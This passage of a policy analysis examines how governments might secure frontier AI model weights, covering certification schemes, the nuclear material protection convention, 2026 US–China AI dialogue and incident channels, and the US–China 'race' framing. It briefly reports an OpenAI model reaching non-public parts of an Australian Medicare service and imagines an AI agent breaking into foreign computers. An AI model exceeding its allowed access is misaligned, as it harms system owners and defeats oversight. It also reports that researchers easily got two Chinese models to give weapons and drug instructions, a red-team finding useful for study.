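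In one version of the scheme, governments would license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. To get a licence for a model, a company would have to prevent unauthorised copying of its weights and code. Data centres would need strong defences against hackers. Trager and colleagues don't specify which attackers these defences should stop, but unlike most similar proposals, theirs treats the theft of weights as a problem for international rules.

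Member states would enforce certification by banning imports of any product whose supply chain involved AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country chips. To be certified, a state would have to write the import bans into its own law. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this scheme, the penalty would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law.

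Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that fails. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, so it already helps to enforce such a scheme. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which is encouraging, although countries have often complied more formally than in practice.

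Certification is harder to enforce for AI than for aviation. Officials can see which country's plane has landed, but they can't easily tell whether a car's designers used a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The penalty may also be too large to use against China. If engineers use AI to design almost everything, refusing to certify China would mean banning most Chinese exports, and few importing countries would do that because a server was poorly secured. Smaller states would take the threat of a ban seriously, but the US and China, which have the most dangerous models, might not.

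The scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would protect secrets better than an international inspectorate. States with less advanced AI might try to use an inspectorate to learn how the leaders build their models, as some are believed to have done with nuclear technology through the IAEA. The scheme would instead use each country's own regulators as a "firewall", so that no foreign official sees the weights or the defences around them. But a government could quietly enforce the standard less strictly on a favoured company and still keep its own certificate.

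They also limit the scheme to civilian AI. It would not cover models that a state builds for its armed forces or spies, and presumably not a copy that its spies had stolen.

### What governments have put forward

No government has adopted either design. Since 2025, governments and the United Nations have produced several proposals and institutions, all meant to include both the United States and China. Judging by the published texts and official summaries, none mentions the security of model weights.

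| Proposal | Who is behind it | Closest it comes to protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | China | Data security |
| Scientific panel and global dialogue on AI (August 2025) | UN General Assembly | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in general |
| Shanghai conference statement (July 2026) | China, as host | Guardrails on frontier models, and keeping AI from terrorists and organised crime |
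| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | China and 28 other states | A general aim of making AI safe |
| Manchester Compact (November 2026) | Britain | Disclosure of incidents, which might include thefts |

China's official case is mostly about fairness. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good" and says that only global solidarity can realise its potential while keeping it safe. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), lists the plan's main themes as infrastructure, uses of AI in different industries, data, openness, sustainability and closing the digital divide. Xiao contrasts this approach with an American one that treats AI as a strategic asset and rations access to it through export controls and alliances.

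In July 2026, the hosts of the World AI Conference in Shanghai warned in their chair's statement that frontier AI could threaten banks, power grids and transport. They asked the world's leading AI companies to proceed cautiously and fit their models with "necessary guardrails". They also wanted states to keep terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and to set up international arrangements for handling a crisis. Xinhua published the full statement in Chinese as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026).

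A rule on guarding weights would fit there, since a leak is one of the likelier ways for a criminal group to get a frontier model without safeguards. But the same statement calls open source an important way to spread the benefits of AI. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that China's government also issued a plan that week promoting open-source development. The two aims are compatible, because a government can encourage some releases and still want companies to secure the models they don't release. China's draft export controls make roughly that distinction. Still, a government that wants many capable models to be free to download has less reason to make weight security a diplomatic priority.

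China's main institutional proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of earlier Chinese proposals. The organisation's main declared purpose is to help poorer countries develop and use AI. Any state may join, but of the founders that Xinhua names, only China has a frontier developer. So for now the organisation could bind Chinese companies at most, and its published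 aims don't suggest that it will inspect them.

Some critics see these initiatives mainly as a bid for standing. The China Media Project, a research group studying Chinese media and political language, argued this in late 2025 in response to a *Nature* article urging other governments to join the Chinese organisation. Its researcher advised expecting "China first, not safety first". The group pointed out that China's 2017 national plan for AI treated a stronger international position as the technology's main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. It also tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and easily got both to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives.

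The tests count against the view that heavy regulation has made Chinese models safe. They don't show how well Chinese companies guard their weights, because a company can have weak safeguards against misuse and still secure its servers well. The argument about motives is also less damaging than it sounds, because most governments, including the American one, seek influence through international bodies. It matters more whether China would accept duties that burden its own companies, and none of its proposals so far contains one on weight security. The China Media Project itself thinks China has to be included, though it doubts that China should lead.

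The UN's two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, have wider membership but little power. One is a panel of 40 scientists that reviews the evidence on AI and may not prescribe policy. The other is a global dialogue where governments discuss AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its agenda includes open AI models but not the theft of closed ones. China supports both bodies, while the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

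Britain has chosen the G20, a smaller group that still includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Incident disclosure is the most promising of these for the security of model weights. If the compact counted the theft of a model as an incident, other states would at least learn that a copy had been stolen. Drafters can easily miss this, as California's largely did. But Burnham has proposed principles, not a treaty, and the G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block anything stricter.

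Eleven days earlier, Trump had made clear how Washington might respond. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management but that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) and Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which credits CBS News, instead report that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The two words sound alike, so somebody may have misheard. If he said "robust", he was opposing strict domestic rules as well, while "globalist" seems aimed only at international ones.

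On either version, a binding treaty on AI in general looks out of reach while Trump is president. Xi Jinping called at the same summit for the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but didn't describe how, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's stated objection was to rules that would "control and stifle" AI, and a rule requiring companies to protect their models from theft would do less of that than most. It would also help protect American intellectual property, an aim of his June order. A narrow agreement on model theft may therefore be the only universal rule with any chance in Washington, although there is no sign that the White House wants one.

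### How states agreed to guard nuclear material

Supporters of ambitious AI treaties often look to nuclear history, though its early record is discouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. On that view, the United States and China won't agree on much about AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

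A standard for guarding models demands less than either of those agreements, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a technology or stop developing it, only to protect what they already have. The closest precedent is therefore the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which rivals agreed to even when relations between them were very bad. It opened for signature in March 1980, less than three months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and both superpowers signed that year. China joined in 1989.

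The arrangement has three layers, one of which is the convention, a short and binding treaty. It sorts material by how useful it would be to a bomb-maker. Two kilograms of plutonium or five of highly enriched uranium are enough for the strictest category. Members must protect material in international transport, treat theft as a crime, and either prosecute or extradite a suspect found on their territory. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended the duty to protect to material in domestic use and storage, and to nuclear plants.

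Separate IAEA recommendations, first issued in 1972, cover fences, guards, access and alarms in detail. These don't bind anyone by themselves, so experts can revise them without a new treaty. However, suppliers have enforced them through export conditions. The United States, for example, exports nuclear material only to countries whose protection is comparable to what the IAEA recommends.

The amended convention leaves enforcement to each state and places responsibility for protecting material "entirely" with the country that has it. International inspectors have no right to check a country's security measures, and outside experts come only by invitation.

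More than 160 countries have joined the convention. It gave them a common scale for rating danger and a shared definition of the crime, and it left thieves fewer places to hide. There is no public evidence that terrorists have ever obtained enough material for a bomb. It is hard to say how much the convention helped prevent this, because foreign aid, summits and the removal of material from vulnerable sites also helped a great deal.

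The convention's shortcomings would probably recur in an AI agreement. It took seven years to come into force, and its amendment took nearly eleven. It covers only material for peaceful use, while over four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes. Signing the convention also doesn't guarantee good security, even in one of its richest member states. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of an American weapons site in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building full of highly enriched uranium.

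### Material can be counted, but weights can be copied

Nuclear material is scarce and heavy, and it gives off radiation. If a plant lost five kilograms of plutonium, a careful stock check should show it, though large plants can't measure every gram. But a stock check wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there. The developer would have to rely on access logs and alarms, which a skilled thief may have switched off.

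Police can also recover stolen nuclear material. In 2006, officers in Georgia arrested a smuggler with about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium, and that uranium could then do no further harm. The convention's members promise to help one another recover stolen material, but such help would be almost useless for an AI model that people had already copied.

Partial success is therefore less useful for AI than for nuclear material. Securing nine-tenths of the world's plutonium limits a thief to what remains, but if nine out of ten developers of equally dangerous models are secure, a model stolen from the tenth can still supply the whole world with copies. This makes a universal agreement more desirable for AI, but one that members half-obey would also achieve less than its nuclear equivalent.

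The danger from AI also changes faster than the danger from nuclear material. Two kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in 1980. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a licence might apply to models trained with more than 10^24 operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had already used about twenty times that, and AISI's hacking tests suggest that any threshold set that year, however sensible, would be in the wrong place now. A treaty on model weights would have to leave such thresholds to guidance that experts could revise every few months.

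The most important difference may be who the likely thief is. The nuclear convention targeted terrorists and smugglers. The superpowers had plenty of plutonium and little reason to steal each other's. With AI, the most capable thieves work for the governments that would have to sign. The United States would like Chinese developers to be secure against criminals but perhaps not against the NSA. China presumably feels the same way about American developers, so neither government has much reason to help the other's developers reach SL5.

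They could more sincerely agree on a lower minimum aimed at criminals and insiders, such as RAND's SL3. This would require little of American frontier developers, which may already be roughly at that level, and would require the most of whichever company is furthest behind. It would also address leaks like those of LLaMA and Miqu. But the standard would soon become harder to meet, because criminals who can rent or steal a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will be much harder to keep out.

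## The case for separate national action with US–China contact

The United States and China could also secure their models separately, with no common standard and no foreign inspectors, and keep talking about the dangers they share. This requires much less of them than a treaty, because neither government would have to trust the other or wait for it to act. Supporters think the two governments will accept little more than this at present.

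### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". He studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. He argues that each country should reduce the risks of its own models for its own security, whatever the other does. In his view, the most important decisions are made within each country, and contact between the two plays a supporting role.

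Contact could improve safety practice on both sides, which would make a cross-border disaster less likely. It could also show each government what the other is doing. Officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume it takes none, which makes them more willing to skip their own.

Sheehan doesn't expect the two sides to believe each other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can't take their word for it. But he thinks a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. He admits that this is evidence of understanding but doesn't guarantee action. A well-briefed official could also sound serious about a risk that none of their country's companies is testing for.

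Sheehan would decide what to share by comparing how much a technique improves a model's safety with how much it improves its capabilities. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. These figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure safety that precisely. The two effects can also be hard to separate. For example, a test of whether a model can design a new pathogen also gives a developer something to train towards. Where the details are too risky to share, Sheehan would have officials discuss their general approach to testing.

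He writes mainly about testing models, but the rule also applies to guarding them. Advice on capping how fast data can leave a building would pass easily, because the cap protects the model without making it more capable. However, the rule doesn't account for the fact that advice that helps a rival keep criminals out also makes the rival's models harder for one's own spies to steal.

Each country could learn from the other. The United States has done technical safety research for longer, while China has spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing that, in Sheehan's view, didn't slow innovation much. He thinks Americans could adopt parts of that system without the censorship.

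Sheehan opposes loosening US chip export controls in exchange for more safety from China. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he thinks US officials should walk away. He argues that safety problems keep changing, so a government has to want to keep working on them and will do it badly if it does so only as a concession. Belfield's plan for a chip agreement depends on governments improving for a reward, which they sometimes do, but it also includes an agency to check the results. Sheehan's approach has no inspectors, so China could easily break a promise made in exchange for chips, and the United States couldn't get the chips back.

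National self-interest may also protect people in other countries. Washington wants to keep Chinese spies away from American model weights, and Beijing wants to keep American spies away from Chinese ones. Many of the measures that stop spies also stop leaks, so they help protect a hospital in Nairobi even if neither government gives it much thought. But a government worried about spies will concentrate on its best models, and it may neglect a second-rank developer whose model would still be dangerous in the hands of criminals.

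Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus and concedes that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

### From Geneva to New York

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, writes that the talks covered AI's risks and global governance, and that they made AI a standing item in official dialogue. Calling it a standing item was optimistic, since the two governments held no further official AI talks for the next two years, as Xiao pointed out in *Foreign Policy* in September 2026. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

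Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). This is probably the closest the talks have publicly come to addressing the security of model weights.

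Little followed at first. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but it didn't mention a protocol. Quartz (2026) reported that the ministry had made no further public comment by late July. Stan noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that the May talks on guardrails produced no signed agreement. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that they meant different things by "stability", with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

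On 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, as Sheehan had wanted, and Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

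China's commerce ministry later called the New York meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). It was the first under Trump, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

### One agreement, two texts

On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Late the following night, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council published its own version the next day.

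The two passages, both in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese "in" November. The White House also wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the State Council kept "AI". The Trump administration currently uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so this difference is mostly stylistic. If the term came to mean only the most advanced systems, the governments could disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

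Officials on the two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and thought the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". That principle was presumably aimed at American export controls, but it is awkward for talks about security, which largely involves guarding against others.

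### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences, and he made no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

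Testing and human control were on the American side's expected agenda, but China's public summary didn't list them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's list didn't include protecting models from theft.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit at which Trump spoke out against AI regulation. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and may have translated his words back into English, so the quotations may not be exact.

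The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should begin without a human. The difference matters because a missile-defence system makes many small decisions faster than a person can follow. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is broader but vaguer than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, and it has little bearing on whether anyone can steal a model.

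Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange due in November. The presidents' conversation may have replaced that exchange.

They plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne suggests that tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will be left for that meeting. AI may come up too, but a wider agreement on it looks unlikely because the United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

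### If a model leaked

The public texts contain almost nothing about how the channel would work if a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco discovered that someone had copied a frontier model's weights.

Neither government's September announcement defines an incident or mentions stolen weights. The American proposal of 20 September concerned incidents that could affect national security, and the theft of a frontier model surely could, but neither announcement included that test. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

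The texts also don't make anyone responsible for reporting. A government can pass on only what it knows, and it may depend on companies to tell it. In the United States, Trump's June order is voluntary, and California's reporting rule would miss most thefts. China's government may hear sooner because its cybersecurity rules require companies to report the more serious incidents within hours, though regulators didn't write those rules with model theft in mind.

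Bessent wants prompt alerts, but the governments have published no deadline. Copies of leaked weights can spread within hours, so an alert after three days would come too late to contain a public leak. Even friendly governments have waited much longer to learn of an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. According to the trade publication Information Age, Australia's government didn't learn of it until September.

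The texts also don't set out what either side should do after an alert. The government receiving it could warn power companies and hospitals, speed up software patches, and order websites in its territory to delete the files. To do this well, it would need to know what the model can do, and the developer might not want to share that with a rival state.

How useful an alert would be, and how likely a government would be to send one, would depend on how the model got out.

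| What happened | What the other government would probably know already | What an alert would do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights appear on public websites | That a model has leaked | Tell defenders which attacks to expect |
| Criminals steal the weights and keep them secret | Nothing | Give early warning, but admit a security failure |
| The other government's own spies steal the weights | Everything | Accuse the thief, or reveal that the victim has noticed |
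| A company's AI agent breaks into computers in the other country | That someone is attacking | Explain that no government ordered it |

The channel looks most useful in the last case, where both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding. It would do little about theft by a state, the threat RAND worried about most. A secret theft by criminals is the difficult case, because a warning would greatly help the other country but embarrass the government that sent it. Without an obligation to report, that government might well stay silent.

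The United States and the Soviet Union made a much more specific agreement in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. Nobody can render a leaked model harmless, but Washington and Beijing could agree in a page or two on what to report and when.

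Christopher LaRoche, who also looked back to Cold War contacts, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, EconoTimes reports. The channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither government has said who would staff the AI channel.

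### Whether talk changes anything

Sceptics can point to the record so far. The Geneva talks had no follow-up for two years. The AI passages that the two governments published in September don't mention Bessent's protocol on non-state groups, the part of the May discussions most relevant to leaks. In November the presidents agreed on a minimum but didn't say what it was.

Defenders reply that the talks are new and that a modest start has value. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. The governments have also made some progress, from agreeing only to talk in May to agreeing on a channel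 by late September.

Sheehan answers that the important work happens at home, so the lack of signed commitments matters less than it seems. This would be more convincing if the domestic work were further along, but neither government has a clear public standard for protecting a frontier model. There would be better evidence that contact works if officials in either country could trace a new rule to something they learned from the other.

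### What each side could give away

Some Americans worry that the talks could help China. A detailed account of how US agencies test for hacking ability would reveal something about what American models can do, and an alert about a theft would show Beijing which company has poor defences. Some also fear that China could use talks to gain time. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up.

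The dialogue as Bessent describes it causes little delay, since it includes no commitment to slow down. It also hasn't stopped Washington from acting against China. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Former US officials argue that Washington gains information from talking to Beijing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for Washington to attend talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

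Asia Times (2026) reported in September that state media and other commentators in China thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. Bessent had claimed roughly the opposite in May, saying that China would not be discussing AI if it were ahead. If each government thinks the other entered the talks out of weakness, neither has much reason to make the first concession.

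If the United States and China each learn that the other tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, both can worry a little less. But knowing which of a rival's companies are poorly guarded mostly helps whoever wants to break in. Testing is therefore an easier subject for these talks than protecting model weights, and Bessent's agenda reflects that.

Contact between Washington and Beijing also leaves out every other government. If a Chinese developer's model leaked, Beijing might warn Washington, but Kenya and Brazil would hear about it only if one of the two chose to tell them. Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council in September for something broader, a series of small agreements leading to a global alert system.

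## Are the United States and China in a race, and what does saying so do to security?

American officials and AI companies have described AI as a race with China since about 2017. They have used the idea to argue for guarding models more closely, and also for regulating the companies that build them more lightly. It combines four claims, and the evidence for each is different:

1. Both states are pursuing the same goal.
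2. Whoever gets there first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. The gap between them is small enough for theft to close.
4. Slowing down for safety hands the win to the rival.

Someone who accepts only the third claim has a good reason to improve security, but accepting the fourth gives them a reason to resist any standard that causes delay, including a security standard.

### What winning would mean

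The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and made "global dominance" the aim. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and benefit most, economically and militarily. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if Americans paused for safety, they could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, also thinks that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson, collects these statements to criticise them, but the view behind them is not foolish.

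A lead in AI can matter even if the race has no finish line. The United States and China could fight a war over Taiwan, and both armed forces expect AI to improve their weapons, intelligence and hacking. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if a war began in those months. In peacetime, the leader's defenders can look for flaws in their own systems before the rival's attackers have an equally good model. Many Americans would also rather see the most capable systems in a country whose voters can remove the government.

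Industry leaders make similar arguments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In 2024 he favoured an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals and offer other states a share of the benefits if they joined. Aschenbrenner thought the survival of the free world was at stake.

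But the defenders disagree about what winning means. Many Biden officials thought the winner would be the first country to build AGI, so they tried to limit China's supply of chips. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, thought the United States would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips widely. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the two views to different groups of companies and donors. American policy has moved between them. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. Less than a year later, his administration made it harder for Chinese companies even to rent such chips abroad.

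### Whether both governments want the same thing

China's published priorities differ from those of the American companies. Its most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. On AGI, the five-year plan Beijing released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and no country won a race for either.

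Spending is consistent with this. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's government also hasn't gathered the country's chips in one place, as a state AGI project would probably require. Some of China's best-known AI scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

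However, a military programme wouldn't appear in an economic plan, and a government can change its mind after seeing what a model can do. There have been some signs that Beijing is doing so since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In July, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that China was moving towards closing its most capable models and limiting access to approved users. Chinese authorities had also told people to uninstall Anthropic's models for fear of American surveillance. But later that month Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called probably the most capable Chinese model in an interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026). A government that thought it was racing to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to have allowed that.

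The first claim is therefore about half right. Leading companies in both countries want to build AGI, and both governments want military and economic strength from AI. But the Chinese state seems to care more about using AI widely than about reaching a particular level of ability first. China could consider itself successful on those terms even if its best model remained months behind.

### How far behind China is

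Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. Six months was the usual estimate among Western experts in September, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with a range of four to fourteen. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

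Chinese sources tend to measure the gap in test scores, which makes it look smaller. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% and called that the lowest on record. Stanford's AI Index had already found a gap of 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), so the two figures presumably measure different things.

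The same gap between two countries' AI models can be described as 3% or as six months. If the best model scores 95% on a test and the best model six months earlier scored 92%, a rival now at 92% is about 3% behind and also six months behind. Months are more useful for security policy because they show roughly how long a country has before its rival's models can do what its own do now.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Both countries have stronger models they haven't released, and nobody has published a good estimate of that gap. American companies probably hold back more, since many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, but this is a guess.

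### Whether a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor is wrong mainly because AI has no finish line like the space race's moon landing. They expect one country to get ahead for a while and the other to catch up, because knowledge spreads. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same. Learning from o1 that the approach worked was enough for competitors to put their effort into it.

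They concede that a few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends on such factories and skills for its chips, but much less for its methods. They also doubt that the first company to sell a good AI model can keep its customers, since people can switch to a cheaper one fairly easily.

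DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's release of o1 that reasoning models worked. But a company that kept a breakthrough secret would not give competitors that signal, so its lead might last longer if nobody stole the breakthrough.

The main argument for a lasting lead is that AI might soon speed up AI research, so that the leader would pull further ahead each month. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish and that the eventual limits will be chips, factories and electricity, where China has advantages. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, far more than the United States did and roughly a third of what the whole American grid has. Arbel and Tokson exaggerate when they write that China added more than the whole American grid has. Their doubts about self-improving AI are also less convincing now than when they published them in May, given Anthropic's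 view that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one when its AI doubles the pace of its research. By the time the Chinese company reaches the same point six months later, the American one has made progress that would once have taken a year, so the gap in ability has doubled. But if the Chinese company then speeds up just as much, it is still only six months behind in time. The American lead becomes lasting only if the Chinese company lacks the chips to speed up as much, or if the United States uses those six months to stop it from following.

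Arbel and Tokson point out that stopping China might involve war, sabotage, or a threat severe enough to make it submit. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to any network. Supporters of the race framing rarely say which of these methods they have in mind. Some may only want a lead long enough to set rules and build defences, which is a much more modest victory.

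### Whether theft could close the gap

Stealing a model can temporarily close a gap of almost any size, because the copy works as well as the original. The gap reopens when the victim trains its next model, unless the thief also obtained the methods or can steal again. If China is six months behind, stealing one new American model might save it six months, which would be valuable but not decisive unless the stolen model could do AI research itself.

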